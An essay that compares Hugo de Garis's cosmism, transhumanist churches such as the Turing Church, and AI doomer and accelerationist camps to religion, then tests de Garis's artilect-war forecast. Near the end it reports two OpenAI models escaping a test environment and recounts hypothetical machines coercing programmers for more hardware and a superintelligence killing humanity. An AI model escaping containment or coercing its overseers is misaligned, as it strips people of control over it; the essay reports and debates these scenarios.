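The ancient texts, such as 1 Enoch and the Book of Revelation, date from about the second century BC to the first century AD, when Greeks and then Romans ruled Israel. Their writers thought that evil was winning but that God would soon defeat it, make a new heaven and a new earth, and give the faithful glorious bodies that would never die.

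Geraci finds the same pattern above all in Moravec and Kurzweil. For them, the trouble with the present world is the body, which learns slowly, forgets quickly and dies. They expect people to enter a new, virtual world inside computers by copying their minds into machines, and they expect powerful minds to bring back the dead by simulating them. Geraci counts de Garis among the supporters of this picture, and cites him on the limits of biological minds, on robotic gods, and on the idea that the laws of physics may make superintelligent machines inevitable.

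De Garis shows much of the first mark. He called the Earth a "prison" and human bodies and minds too primitive to escape from it, and he resented having only about eighty years to live. But he was complaining about natural limits that were nobody's fault, whereas the ancient writers were complaining of injustice. In a passage of 1 Enoch that Geraci quotes in *Science borrowed salvation from Christianity*, the faithful say they have become "the food of the sinners". Geraci also attributes to these authors a sharp division between mind and body. That division suits someone who hopes to leave his body behind, but it fits poorly with de Garis's view that a mind is what matter does when it is put together in the right way.

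Cosmism only partly fits the second mark. Geraci points out that most films called apocalyptic are just about the end, with nothing better afterwards. In the ancient texts, a better world follows the end of this one, so believers are optimists at heart. De Garis expects a terrible war, perhaps followed by artilects exploring the universe. That may be a new heaven on a cosmic scale, but for humans it could easily be an end with nothing better after it. The ancient writers were also sure who would win, whereas de Garis thought the terrans might win, and that even a cosmist victory would leave humanity at the mercy of machines whose intentions nobody could know.

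The third mark, the transformation of believers, fits cosmism least well. Paul promised the Corinthians that they would all be changed, but de Garis's cosmists build a god and remain human themselves, for as long as the god allows. In 2008 de Garis wrote that the cyborgs are the ones who "want to 'become gods'". He wrote in the manuscript that it "would be nice to be an artilect, a god", though in the same passage he asked why he shouldn't just build one instead. Geraci mentions two authors who depart from the pattern, one because he expects people to become cyborgs and the other because he is vague about what will happen to them. De Garis departs from it too. Goertzel and Prisco follow it, since in their Ten Cosmist Convictions they look forward to uploaded minds and the resurrection of the dead.

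Among religious figures, de Garis most resembles the forerunner. He hoped to be "the dream's prophet" and to inspire later generations to finish work he wouldn't live to see completed. Moses also died before reaching the promised land, but his people did reach it, whereas de Garis's successors may be wiped out if they succeed.

Geraci also claims that such hopes are the result of Jewish and Christian apocalyptic belief. Likeness alone can't establish this, because people everywhere are afraid of dying, and a programmer who makes backups every night could think of copying a mind without reading the Book of Revelation. Geraci's best evidence is a comparison with Japan, where Shinto attributes spiritual power to natural and manufactured objects alike. In the early days of industrial robots, Shinto priests sometimes performed rituals when the machines arrived at a factory, and workers brought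 them flowers. An Osaka engineer said that people there think of a machine as "a friend or partner". One would expect this sort of difference if religion shapes what people hope for from robots. But it is only one comparison, and Japan differs from the United States in many ways besides religion.

### Orders and churches

By Durkheim's definition there is no religion without a community, and de Garis never founded one. Others with similar hopes have tried.

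The Order of Cosmic Engineers began in 2008. According to the World Religions and Spirituality Project's *Turing Church Timeline*, it held its first large meeting in a city in the online game World of Warcraft. Its founders called it the world's first "UNreligion" because they didn't want to believe anything on faith. Philippe Van Nedervelde (2008), who introduced it at a conference that year, said it would keep the social life and ethical insights of religions and leave out their faults. The aims he read out began with building a community and went on to uploading minds and creating new universes. The members never got far past building a community. Prisco later told Goertzel (2014), in *The Turing Church and Open Source Religion*, that they shared the same loose ideas but couldn't agree on their exact message.

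Prisco therefore designed his next group, the Turing Church, so that nobody would have to agree. He announced it in 2010. It has no official doctrine or central authority, and it leaves out what he calls "zoning norms", the petty rules about how to live that he finds in most religions. He told people who wanted to be members not to ask, and "just be one". Its central ideas are that people will go to the stars, where they will find gods, build gods and become gods, and that they will use science to resurrect the dead. In August 2019 its Facebook group had 860 members. Its leaders are called editors and admins. It holds online workshops, the first of which was four hours of talks and discussion.

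Prisco finds a comfort about death in the Turing Church that de Garis's cosmism doesn't offer. He told Goertzel that people who learn to think his way stop fearing death and are no longer paralysed by grief for someone they love, because they expect to meet again. When his friend Fred Chamberlain died in 2012 and had his brain frozen, Prisco headed his tribute "Good bye, Fred, see you soon". People say similar things at church funerals. But the comfort depends on believing that the dead will be resurrected. Goertzel shares most of Prisco's outlook but has no strong opinion on whether anyone will do this, so he takes little comfort from the idea.

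Goertzel also doubted that a church without rules would grow, because most people want more guidance. He recalled that there were many Gnostic sects in the first centuries after Christ, and that the most authoritarian group, which was better organised, became the Catholic Church. Prisco answered that beer is very popular even though people drink different brands. Research on churches supports Goertzel. The economist Laurence Iannaccone argued in the 1990s that strict churches are often strong because their demands put off people who would come for the company and contribute nothing. If he is right, some of the "bad stuff" in religion helps to sustain the good stuff.

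Way of the Future had the opposite problem, because it had a leader and rules but hardly any followers. Anthony Levandowski, an engineer who worked on Google's self-driving cars, registered it as a religious corporation in 2015. Its tax filing, quoted in TechNewsWorld's *The Rise of AI*, gives its purpose as "the realization, acceptance, and worship of a Godhead based on Artificial Intelligence", which is also de Garis's idea. According to Valentino's *The Churches of Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the church reported no activities, income or spending for its first two years, and had no liturgy or place of worship at the start of 2017. In May 2017 Uber, where Levandowski then worked, threatened to dismiss him for not cooperating in a lawsuit over files he had taken from Google. The next day he drafted the church's bylaws, which made him its leader until he resigned or died.

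Axios' *Anthony Levandowski's Church of AI has shut down* (2021) reports that Levandowski later closed the church, which was officially dissolved at the end of 2020. Its $175,172 went to a civil rights fund. In 2023 Levandowski said he had revived it, and Religion Watch's *On/File* (2023) repeats a report that it already had a couple of thousand followers. Valentino looked for them and found a Reddit group with 342 members, which may have nothing to do with Levandowski. The group did have a rite, a weekly prayer, and one week the text was a passage in which a chatbot called itself "the ghost in the machine".

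It is hard to know how seriously to take this religious language. In *Networks, Cryptography, and the Next World to Come*, Pucheu (2024), who studies cryptocurrency enthusiasts, warns that Americans use such language both sincerely and for effect, and that Europeans tend to mistake all of it for faith. One Bitcoin "church" was closer to a practical joke. Verdon's description of effective accelerationism as a "meta-religion" needs the same caution, since he has also called it a "memetic optimism virus", "a form of spirituality" and "not a cult", and may simply enjoy coining slogans. He comes closer to the old apocalypses when he talks about his opponents. Forbes' *Who Is BasedBeffJezos, The Leader Of The Tech Elite's 'E/Acc' Movement?* quotes him as saying that doomers "are instrumental to forces of evil".

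| | Members | Rites | Rules for living |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Garis's cosmism | No organised group | None | None |
| Order of Cosmic Engineers | A small group, now gone | Meetings in online games | None that lasted |
| Turing Church | 860 on Facebook in 2019 | Online workshops, no set ritual | None, on principle |
| Way of the Future | Perhaps 2,000 claimed, 342 found in a group of the same name | A weekly prayer in that group | Bylaws about who leads |
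| Effective accelerationism | Supporters online, no enrolment | None known | None known |

De Garis's cosmism has four of the nine features on Alston's list: awe, a picture of the world, a purpose to organise a life around, and, in the artilect, something like a sacred object. It half meets a fifth, because its god does not exist yet. It has no ritual, prayer, congregation or moral code, though the Turing Church adds a loose community. Pucheu faced the same difficulty and decided not to call such movements religions in the strict sense. He prefers the sociologist Georg Simmel's word "religiosity", a more diluted kind of experience that doesn't need a church. The word describes de Garis well.

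### Who gets to say what counts as religion

Syed Mustafa Ali, who lectures on computing at the Open University in Britain, thinks Geraci's comparison is too narrow. Geraci remarks that Apocalyptic AI reflects "our traditionally religious concerns", and in *"White Crisis" and/as "Existential Risk"*, Ali (2019) objects that "our" refers to Christians and Jews in the West. He argues that religion and race have been linked since before Columbus, and that Geraci leaves out race. Geraci also says little about Islam as the enemy against which Christian Europe defined itself. Ali's example is the medieval monk Joachim of Fiore, whose prophecies of a new age influenced later Western ideas of progress. Joachim identified the Muslim ruler Saladin with the Antichrist, and Columbus, who shared many of Joachim's views, hoped to free Jerusalem.

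The complaint about "we" is fair. Anyone who takes Revelation as the model will find the writers who sound like it, and may miss a likeness to something else. De Garis's own example of what cosmism could do for people, for instance, was the rise of Islam.

Ali's larger claim is that Apocalyptic AI, along with talk of AI wiping out humanity, may be a strategy for preserving white dominance while others challenge it. His evidence is that the people involved are mostly white, male and Western, and that fears for civilisation have accompanied fears for white supremacy before, as in the early twentieth century. The first point fairly describes who wrote the books, but it doesn't show what the writers are trying to do, and human extinction would include white people. Ali allows that the strategy may be "merely rhetorical", which makes it hard to say what evidence would count against it. Even so,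 Geraci and Robinson (2019) called the criticism powerful in *Introduction to the Symposium on Artificial Intelligence and Apocalypticism* and published it alongside their own essay.

Many transhumanists object for the simpler reason that they don't consider themselves religious. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh, quoted in Berliner Gazette's *Artificial Revelations Between Enchantment and Enhancement*, says they usually keep their distance from religion. Vice's *The Turing Church Preaches the Religion of the Future* describes some as passionately atheistic. Goertzel calls his cosmism a practical philosophy, and in *What Is Cosmism?* he takes "nothing as axiomatic".

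What people call themselves is some evidence of whether they are religious, but it can't settle the question. Geraci mentions a scholar of Japan whose acquaintances regularly assure him that Japanese religion no longer exists, though religious ideas and activities are all around them. De Garis's insistence that cosmism is a religion doesn't settle it either. Prisco gave the most sensible answer in 2008, when he said he would accept the label if religion means seeking transcendence, meaning and purpose. He has since written that people need "a religion for Spaceship Earth".

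The transhumanists' better argument is that they would change their minds if the evidence changed, and religious believers wouldn't. Many believers do change their minds, and some churches, such as the Unitarians, have no creed to give up. But willingness to revise a belief is a real difference where it exists, and we can look for it. De Garis's estimates of how far an artilect would surpass a human brain differed by a factor of a trillion between 2001 and 2008, yet he was equally in awe of it both times.

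## Whether the opponents are religious too, and what the comparison proves

De Garis called cosmism a religion but did not say the same of its opponents. Yet he wrote that terrans see human beings as "the ultimate concern of the human species", and in 1957 the theologian Paul Tillich defined faith as being ultimately concerned with something. Terrans have a faith by that definition, but the definition is broad enough to include anyone who cares only about money. Looking for particular features that many religions share is more useful. Opponents of superintelligence might expect the world to end, hold humanity sacred, observe taboos, seek converts and form a close community.

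### An end without a paradise

Doomers think the world as we know it will probably end if somebody builds a superintelligence. In *The AI Apocalypse*, Thelot (2026) argues that their story has the same six stages as millenarian prophecy, in which a catastrophe comes before a perfect age.

| Stage | In religious prophecy | In the AI version, according to Thelot |
|---|---|---|
| Soiled state | People are deeply discontented with the world | Human bodies and minds are flawed |
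| Prophecy | A prophet warns of a cataclysm | AI will free people from their mortal bodies |
| Tribulation | War, famine and collapse leave only the worthy | People lose their jobs and society is thrown into turmoil |
| Existential risk | Good and evil meet in a final struggle | A misaligned superintelligence could end humanity |
| Intervention | A divine figure saves humanity | A researcher solves the alignment problem |
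| Utopia | A heavenly kingdom begins on Earth | People enjoy abundance and live on as digital minds |

Much of the right-hand column comes from the enthusiasts, who complain about mortal bodies, promise an escape from them and expect a paradise. A terran expects only the turmoil and the danger, and hopes that ordinary life will go on. Thelot's pattern fits people who fear superintelligence but also want a safe one better than it fits terrans. Cade Metz of the *New York Times* found this combination among the Rationalists, the community around Eliezer Yudkowsky. According to a summary by the Christian radio programme Point of View, he wrote that they believe AI "can deliver a better life if it doesn't destroy humanity first".

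Thelot also says that in both stories the cataclysm is inevitable, and necessary for the paradise to come. But doomers want to prevent it, and Yudkowsky says that "only law can prevent extinction". Believers in the Last Judgment don't think people can prevent it. Some biblical prophecies are conditional, though. Jonah told the people of Nineveh that God would destroy their city in forty days, but they repented and God spared them. Jonah was angry that the disaster didn't come, but doomers are still more like him than like the author of Revelation.

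The historian Thomas Moynihan, who has written a book on the idea of human extinction, sees a deeper difference between apocalypse and extinction. In *Untangling Religion From Our AI Debates*, he writes that apocalypse gives people "a sense of an ending", whereas extinction is "only the ending of sense". In an apocalypse, the good are rewarded, the wicked are punished and history turns out to have had a point. After an extinction, the universe goes on with nobody left to care about right and wrong, so the idea offers little comfort to anyone looking for it.

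### Taboos, converts and parties

Psychologists call a value sacred when people refuse to trade it for anything and are offended by the offer. Humanity is sacred in this sense to de Garis's strict terran, who accepts no risk of extinction for any benefit, but not to a supporter of a pause who would accept a one-in-a-million risk.

The Rationalists have had at least one taboo. In 2010 someone suggested on their website, LessWrong, that a future AI might punish people who had known it was possible and hadn't helped to build it. Yudkowsky deleted the post and banned the subject for several years. The idea resembles hell, and Yudkowsky treated it as a church might treat a dangerous book. But people who break with the group today don't seem to suffer much for it. When one former doomer publicly explained giving up the view, hundreds of people answered. Deep Dish's *Highlights From the Comments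 on AI Doom* calls their criticisms mostly very good and changes position on one part of the argument.

Émile Torres grew up evangelical, left the faith, and found that transhumanism filled "a religion-shaped hole". According to the May 2026 Religion News Service article *Is a secular religion propelling the AI race?*, Torres now claims to be an "ardent apostate" from transhumanism as well. In the same article, the humanist chaplain Greg Epstein compares accelerationists and doomers to rival "sects or denominations" and says, "They really want to convert us all." But political parties and vegetarians want converts too, and Torres converted to transhumanism, which promises much more than a ban on superintelligent machines does.

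The evidence that the Rationalists are a close community is better. Metz compared their habits to a Bible study, and the Catholic theologian Ilia Delio told him that they have the text, story and ritual of a religion. Ozy Brennan, a Rationalist writer, told Religion News Service about regularly going to parties where "half of the party thinks that the other half is driving humanity extinct". The community is certainly close and, if Brennan's description is accurate, also unusually tolerant of disagreement.

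Nearly all of this evidence is about a few overlapping social circles around San Francisco. The 64 percent of Americans who told pollsters they wanted no superintelligence until it was safe don't read the same texts or go to the same parties, and most have probably never heard of Yudkowsky. The core of the opposition has some features of a religion, but a much larger number of opponents simply hold an opinion.

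### Andreessen's charge

In 2023 Marc Andreessen called those who warn about AI a "cult" with "a full panoply of cult behaviors and beliefs". Silicon Republic's *A16z’s Marc Andreessen speaks out against AI doomer cults* also quotes him saying it had drawn in wealthy donors and some industry experts. He meant this to show the cult's reach, but experts may also join a movement because its arguments are good.

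In April 2026, on the day somebody attacked Sam Altman's house, Andreessen wrote that "proselytizers of an apocalypse cult" are morally and legally responsible for their followers' violence, and added a photograph of Charles Manson. Manson sent his followers to murder people, whereas Yudkowsky and most other advocates of AI safety condemned the attack. A stranger can respond with violence even to a sincere and correct warning of a terrible danger.

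Brennan objects to the picture of two sects. Brennan says Andreessen expects AI to change the world about as much as the internet did, while many safety advocates think it could kill everyone or make people immortal. Andreessen's own remarks support this. In *Marc Andreessen on AI Winters and Agent Breakthroughs* (2026), an interview his firm, a16z, posted that same month, he said change will come more slowly than either utopians or doomers expect, because eight billion people are messy. He may be wrong, but this is hardly a prophecy. Brennan does admit that the two sides are somewhat alike, and remarks that Lutherans most hate "a different kind of Lutheran".

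Andreessen's opponents have used the word "cult" against the builders too. In *What Policymakers and the Public Need to Know* (September 2026), Maréchal described the industry as promising investors an all-knowing, all-powerful being that would solve every human problem. She asked why the economy and democracy should depend on "cult-like beliefs". If each side can call the other a cult on similar evidence, we can't use the word to decide which side is right.

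### What churches have said

Other critics of AI are openly religious. Pope Leo XIV has spoken about its dangers since shortly after his election in May 2025. According to the USCCB's *Pope nixes 'virtual pope' idea, explains concerns about AI*, he refused a request to authorise an artificial pope that would give personal audiences online. But Matthew Sanders, whose company makes AI products for Catholics, told Religion News Service in 2025 that a pope who called for a halt to AI development would be "wasting his time", because China and the United States would carry on.

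In May 2026 Pope Leo published his first encyclical, *Magnifica Humanitas*, which calls for robust regulation of AI. Chris Olah, a co-founder of Anthropic, spoke at its launch. According to PBS News, he asked for critics "who will tell the labs when we are failing" and for "moral voices that the incentives cannot bend". But the American interior secretary, Doug Burgum, told a television interviewer that he hadn't known "tech editorializing" was part of a pope's role, as America Magazine (2026) reported. Burgum was objecting to who was speaking, and his objection has no bearing on whether the encyclical's claims are true.

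*What Pope Leo has said about an 'A.I. pause'* (Wysocki, 2026) points out that the pope had been talking about a pause long before several AI leaders called for a slowdown that September. In *Experts* (Gina Christian, 2026), two Catholic experts on AI said that the calls were worth heeding. Faith leaders had also signed the October 2025 statement against superintelligence. But de Garis's terrans want much more than a pause or regulation. *Religious leaders join pushback against AI personhood* (WORLD, 2026) reports that more than 200 clergy, theologians and interfaith leaders signed a statement in December 2026 against giving AI the legal status of a person. Someone could fully agree with that statement and still build an artilect that had no rights.

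Some preachers connect AI with the end of the world. *AI Has a God Problem* (Higgins, 2026), a *Wall Street Journal* article, describes a sermon by Joseph Hutchinson, a Baptist pastor in South Carolina with a congregation of about 150. Hutchinson began with the Book of Revelation and warned that "AI wants to be God". He said that in about fifty years of preaching he had never heard so much anxiety about anything else, including wars and the economy. He also said that the more people hear predictions of doom, the more they conclude that the preacher and the Bible must have been right. This inference is poor because plagues and world wars also seemed to confirm Revelation.

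Christians also value people for a different reason than de Garis's terrans do. They usually hold that human beings matter because God made them in his image, so their ultimate concern is God rather than humanity. They may therefore object to an artilect as a false god even if it never harms anyone. Atheists can't share that objection, but they can still join the demand for regulation. The secular campaign PauseAI discussed the encyclical in *Let’s disarm AI, says Pope Leo*, alongside its own worries about jobs and democratic consent.

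### Describing, explaining and discrediting

Some people compare a movement to a religion to describe the movement, others to explain why people join it, and others to discredit its claims.

Comparing a view to religion can show where to look for mistakes in it. Moynihan compares worries about superintelligence with a medieval debate about God's power. Some theologians, wanting to deny that anything limited God, distinguished what he had chosen to do from everything he could do, including things people would find monstrous. Researchers now distinguish aligned from unaligned superintelligence in a similar way. Moynihan also finds an old hope among some who worry about AI, that an aligned machine would answer every question for good and bring history to a happy end. He thinks this hope is a mistake because people learn by revising their values, and a machine that permanently fixed today's values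 would stop them. His criticism is useful and right, but it doesn't depend on the medieval parallel.

Webworm's *Silicon Valley Has a God Problem* reasonably leaves the debunking to others and asks where the beliefs come from, but any answer has to be compared with other explanations. One is money. In *The Psychology of AI Doom*, the AI researcher Andrew Ng (2025) writes that companies have used fear of AI to push for rules that burden their competitors, and that some entrepreneurs have used it to excite investors. But other people joined the worried side for reasons unrelated to money or a lost faith. Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, used to think that general AI was decades away. He shortened his estimate in 2023 as the machines improved, left Google, and later put the chance that AI would wipe out humanity at 10 to 20 percent, a figure Doyle cites. Researchers could test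 whether a religious longing draws people in by checking whether doomers have lost a faith more often than colleagues who know as much about AI and aren't worried.

Ng also says that scenarios in which AI takes over rest "less on science than science fiction". If he can show that, it makes sense to then ask why clever people believe them. C. S. Lewis complained in the 1940s that people often explain how an opponent came to be so silly without first showing that he is wrong.

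Thelot tries to discredit the warnings solely through their likeness to religion, inferring from it that they matter less for policy and are more interesting as an expression of "repressed ancient anxieties". But neither a theory's likeness to religion nor its author's faith determines whether it is true. In 1931 Georges Lemaître, a Catholic priest, proposed that the universe had grown from a single "primeval atom". Some physicists distrusted the idea partly because it sounded like Genesis. Most accepted it after two radio astronomers announced in 1965 that they had found faint radiation left over from the early universe.

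A little arithmetic shows how weak the evidence from likeness is. By the ordinary rule for updating a probability,

new odds = old odds × (chance that a true warning sounds apocalyptic ÷ chance that a false one does)

Any warning that everybody may die will sound apocalyptic, whether it is true or false. Suppose that true warnings sound that way 90 percent of the time and false ones 95 percent. Someone who had put the chance of catastrophe at 10 percent should then lower it to about 9.5 percent. The warnings of nuclear war in the 1950s were about real bombs, and they also resembled Revelation, with fire falling from the sky.

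Thelot also points to a list of more than 200 public predictions that the world would end, and every one whose date has passed was wrong. This is a good reason to distrust people who announce dates. It is less useful for judging whether extinction is possible, because nobody would survive to record a correct prediction. Most of those prophets also relied on scripture, so their failures are weak evidence about forecasts based on what machines can do.

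Moynihan describes an older version of this quarrel. In 1949 the German philosopher Karl Löwith argued that the modern belief in progress is only the Christian hope of salvation in disguise, so people have no right to call it rational. Hans Blumenberg replied in the 1960s that progress was a sensible idea, based on the fact that knowledge accumulates, and was not taken from Christianity. But Christianity had taught people to expect history to have a goal, he argued, and when the end kept failing to arrive, they made the mistake of stretching the idea of progress to explain the purpose of all history.

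Blumenberg's view suggests that it is fair to judge each camp's claims separately. Cosmists may have good reasons to think that machines will become very intelligent, and doomers may have good reasons to fear a machine nobody can control. But cosmists may have poor reasons to think that creating such machines is the purpose of the cosmos, as doomers may for thinking that everything depends on this generation. Moynihan thinks he may have overreached in this way at the end of his own book. He also insists that the religious echoes don't rule out AI being an extreme danger.

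Where a belief came from matters when people have to take somebody's word for it. Ten friends' agreement is good evidence if they reached the same conclusion separately, but counts for little more than one person's opinion if nine of them picked it up from the tenth. Duncan (2026), in *Sex, AI, and the Apocalypse*, describes the Rationalists' history as having a prophet, a gospel and apostles, and asks whether people from that community deserve public trust on AI. The question is reasonable, because few voters can check a technical argument for themselves. If the answer is no, voters would have a reason to ask someone else, but the argument could still be sound.

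### Whether believers revise their forecasts

The comparison would tell us more if it measured something that separates faith from ordinary opinion. One candidate is whether people change their forecasts when the evidence changes. A good sign is that they say beforehand what would change their minds, and then move in whichever direction the evidence points before a deadline forces them to. Moving a date isn't enough, because prophets do that too. The American preacher William Miller calculated from the Bible that Christ would return by March 1844. When March passed, his followers settled on 22 October. When that date also passed, some of them decided that something had happened that day in heaven, which nobody could check.

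*AI 2027*, which Scott Alexander and others published in April 2025, is a forecast from the worried side that can be checked. In one of its endings, a superintelligence kills almost everyone with biological weapons in mid-2030. Steven Pinker (2026), in *Will We All Go Together When We Go?*, remarked that the authors' most likely year, 2027, was then six weeks away. But 2027 was their most likely year for the arrival of machines that outdo people, not for the killing, and their median estimates were later. In November 2025 the lead author, Daniel Kokotajlo, said that progress was somewhat slower than in the scenario and that he now expected about 2030. Unlike Miller's followers, he changed his estimate with more than a year to go, in response to how fast the machines were improving.

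The forecasters did less to expose their central fear to evidence. A later date for superintelligence doesn't make it any less deadly. Alexander has put the chance that AI will wipe out humanity at between one in five and one in three, so he thinks survival is more likely than not, a more modest prediction than most prophets have made. Still, a sceptic would want to know what machines would have to do for him to halve that estimate, and *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* makes this complaint. One reader replied on the Effective Altruism Forum that it is a mistake to insist on only one kind of evidence, and that Yudkowsky had anticipated this in "the sequences", his long series of early essays. The reader is right about evidence, since engineers condemn bridges on the basis of calculations before they collapse, though citing the founder's writings to settle an argument does resemble quoting scripture.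 Other people in the debate have changed their minds about the danger itself. A collection of posts by segyges includes one whose author had moved strongly towards thinking that alignment for present-day systems is fairly straightforward, within six months.

Andreessen, on the other side, demanded a test that his own position doesn't offer. In *Why AI Will Save the World* (Andreessen Horowitz, 2023), he asked the doomers, "What would falsify the hypothesis?" and then questioned their motives. He also wrote that people own and control AI like any other technology, and called the idea that it might decide to kill humanity a "category error". If the idea is a category error, like asking what the number seven weighs, then no observation could ever count in its favour, and so none could falsify his position.

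His claim about control is easier to check. In July 2026 two OpenAI models reportedly escaped from a closed test environment, and more than 1,100 employees of AI companies signed a letter asking the American government to support tools for "deliberately pacing" development, according to Fortune (2026). Neither event shows that a machine wants to kill anyone, but people don't usually have to worry that other technologies will escape. Andreessen's attack on the "apocalypse cult" came three months earlier, so it can't show how he reacted to the news, but it does show that three years of rapid progress had barely changed his opinion of the doomers.

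Others who favoured speed have shifted their position a little. The Trump administration, which America Magazine called a "relentless cheerleader" for AI in May 2026, later issued an order requiring thirty days of security analysis before the most advanced models go on general release. Dispatches interprets the order as some recognition that AI carries risks, but not as a belief that it is inherently dangerous. Governments also respond to voters, so the order is weaker evidence of a change of mind than Kokotajlo's new date, which he had no need to announce.

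## The predicted war and how people actually divide

De Garis predicted a war over artilects late this century that would kill billions of people. It is too early to test that prediction, but we can check the steps he said would lead to war, his explanation of the number of dead, and his evidence that people divide evenly.

### From household robots to a purge

In the 2008 paper, de Garis expected events to run in this order:

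1. Artificial brains become the world's largest industry, and household robots get smarter every year.
2. Their owners notice the robots catching up with them and ask whether anyone should set a limit.
3. Cosmist, terran and cyborg political parties form, and the debate grows less polite.
4. Alarm turns to panic. People assassinate the heads of brain-building companies and burn down robot factories.
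5. The terrans seize the world government that he thought would probably exist by mid-century, and start killing cosmists and cyborgs by the million.
6. The cosmists, who have seen this coming and armed themselves, hit back.

The 2001 manuscript gives more weight to accidents. De Garis reasoned from Murphy's law that once machines are clever enough to do something terrible, one of them eventually will. A household robot might poison its owners' drinks, or a network of machines might threaten to switch off millions of others unless its programmers gave it more hardware. After enough incidents, the United Nations would try to ban machines above a safe level of intelligence. Terran countries would spy on known cosmists and drive them out of their jobs, and the cosmists would go underground and then into space. War would start when the terrans found them. If the terrans won, a new generation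 of cosmists would try again, and he expected the cosmists to win in the end.

The two versions don't fit together well. In the 2001 version, fear persuades most people and nearly every country turns terran before the fighting starts, so the terrans don't need a coup. In the 2008 version, they carry one out against the kind of world government that was supposed to end major wars. De Garis admitted that the details were guesswork and invited readers to think of something more realistic. He insisted only that most routes led to "gigadeath".

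He listed eight alternatives to this war. In one, the terrans kill all the cosmists before they can organise. In others, cosmism becomes so unpopular that it dies out, the cosmists flee into space and perish there, or alien super-artilects save humanity. He thought none was probable and asked readers to write to him if they had a better one, saying it would help him sleep. In all eight, either one side disappears or humanity is lucky with the machines. He left out the possibility that both sides live for decades under a law that neither likes, which is how most bitter disputes end.

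### Why the terrans would strike first

People often hate each other's politics without killing anyone, so de Garis has to explain why this dispute would lead to war. His explanation is timing. He gave the terrans about even odds in a war against other humans and no chance against advanced artilects, so if they are going to fight, they should do it before the artilects exist. The cosmists can work this out too, so they arm, which gives the terrans a reason to attack sooner.

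The political scientist James Fearon pointed out in 1995 that wars destroy so much that there is nearly always some settlement both sides would prefer to fighting. Anyone who predicts a war has to explain why the two sides will fail to reach it. De Garis's explanation assumes that the terrans' chance of winning is running out, that they can't trust any agreement, and that they have no less destructive way to stop the work.

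De Garis himself had doubts about the first assumption. In the glossary to the manuscript, he defines the "climbing time" as the years between the first signs of intelligence in machines and the point where their intelligence shoots up. He thought that if this was under about five years, the camps wouldn't have time to form and there would be no artilect war. Ten years might be long enough for a war. He guessed that the climb would take at least ten years and would not begin before 2030.

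The rise of machines towards surpassing human intelligence seems to have begun early. If the first signs came with ChatGPT in November 2022, de Garis's five years end in November 2027. Daniel Kokotajlo's estimate that machines will outdo people by about 2030 would mean a rise of seven or eight years, which is between de Garis's two figures. The terrans would also need to know roughly when their chance to act will end, and experts' dates differ by decades.

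The assumption about agreements would be easier to defend if people could build artilects alone at home, but de Garis himself thought individuals were unlikely to get the equipment. As long as the most advanced AI needs large buildings full of chips, a government can check whether a rival is keeping an agreement. It can also cut off a data centre's electricity, which is a much less drastic way to stop the work than killing the people who do it.

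Suppose, though, that all three assumptions hold, and that a terran attack would end the danger for ever. Let q be the chance that artilects would otherwise kill everyone. On a bare count of lives, the war saves more people than it kills only if

q > number killed in the war ÷ number of people alive

De Garis's terrans plan to kill a few million cosmists. If that means 8 million out of 8 billion people, q would only have to be above 0.1 percent, and someone who thinks artilects are at all dangerous might convince himself that the attack is justified. But de Garis predicted that the cosmists would fight back and that billions would die. With 1.2 billion dead, q would have to be above 15 percent, and with 6.6 billion dead, above 82 percent. He also predicted that new cosmists would keep appearing, so the attack wouldn't end the danger.

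The count does not reflect that the purge would be mass murder. One of the terrans' best arguments against the cosmists is that nobody may risk other people's lives without their consent, and it applies far more clearly to the purge than to building a machine.

For the war to start as de Garis described, the terrans must expect a quick purge and be badly wrong. Many Europeans made a similar mistake in 1914, when they expected a short war. But de Garis also described each side as following the other's arguments closely, so the terrans would know about the cosmists' weapons. They might still blunder into a first strike, but he gave little reason to think it almost certain.

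### Where the billions come from

The figure of billions comes from a graph. In the 2008 paper, de Garis marked the Napoleonic Wars at 1 million dead, the First World War at 20 million and the Second at 50 to 100 million, and then continued the curve to the late twenty-first century. The sum is easy to redo. From 1815 to 1945 is 130 years. If the toll keeps growing at the same rate for another 135 years, then

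toll in 2080 = W × (W ÷ N)^(135/130)

where N is the number killed in the Napoleonic Wars and W the number killed in the Second World War. With 1 million and 75 million, the toll grew 75-fold in the first period, and it grows about 89-fold in the second, to 6.6 billion. But most historians put the deaths in the Napoleonic Wars at several million. With 5 million, the answer drops to 1.2 billion.

| Napoleonic Wars | Second World War | Projected toll in 2080 |
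|---|---|---|
| 1 million | 50 million | 2.9 billion |
| 1 million | 75 million | 6.6 billion |
| 1 million | 100 million | 11.9 billion |
| 5 million | 50 million | 0.5 billion |
| 5 million | 75 million | 1.2 billion |
| 5 million | 100 million | 2.2 billion |

The highest figure is larger than the population the United Nations expects in 2080, about 10 billion. The lowest would still be the worst disaster in history, but it is too low to count as "gigadeath". Both are consistent with defensible estimates of the wars on the graph, so we can't use the method to estimate even roughly how many people would die.

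The choice of wars matters as much as the estimates. The Taiping Rebellion in China, which ended in 1864, killed at least 20 million people by most accounts, about as many as de Garis gives for the First World War. A curve drawn from the Taiping death toll to that of the Second World War reaches only about 700 million by 2080. De Garis also started with a war fought mainly in Europe and included none after 1945. His curve predicts that a major war in 2026 would kill about 1.1 billion people, but the deadliest wars since 1945 have each killed a few million.

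De Garis could fairly reply that the great powers haven't fought each other directly on that scale since 1945, and that a nuclear war between them might well kill a billion people. The computer scientist Aaron Clauset calculated in 2018 that the relative peace since the Second World War would have to last at least another century before anyone could be confident that it wasn't luck. But if the curve applies only to wars fought with the worst weapons available, it estimates how bad such a war could be, not how likely one is. The estimated toll would also be the same for a war over Taiwan, since it doesn't depend on artilects.

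### A show of hands

De Garis's evidence that people divide evenly comes from his lectures. At the end, he would ask the audience whether people should build artilects despite the risk that the machines would wipe out humanity. In the manuscript, he wrote that he had first expected about 10 percent to vote cosmist and 90 percent terran. Instead, the votes came out at 50/50, 60/40 or 40/60, which made him gloomier about the war.

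He didn't report how many people voted, or where. In an audience of a hundred, chance can easily move the result ten points up or down, so his three results could all come from the same even split. Repeating the vote at many lectures would reduce the effect of chance, but it wouldn't correct for a bias in who attends. In 1936 the American magazine *Literary Digest* collected more than two million replies to a presidential poll and confidently predicted the wrong winner, because its readers and the others on its mailing lists weren't typical voters.

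People who choose to hear a lecture on godlike machines are not typical either. Many of de Garis's listeners were students and researchers in computing, and they voted by raising their hands in front of friends and colleagues. They had just heard de Garis, a cosmist, speak for an hour. He praised artilects but also gave the terran case and described a war that would kill billions, so it is hard to say which way the talk pushed them. He offered them only yes and no, so anyone who wanted to wait until the machines were safe had to pick a side or abstain.

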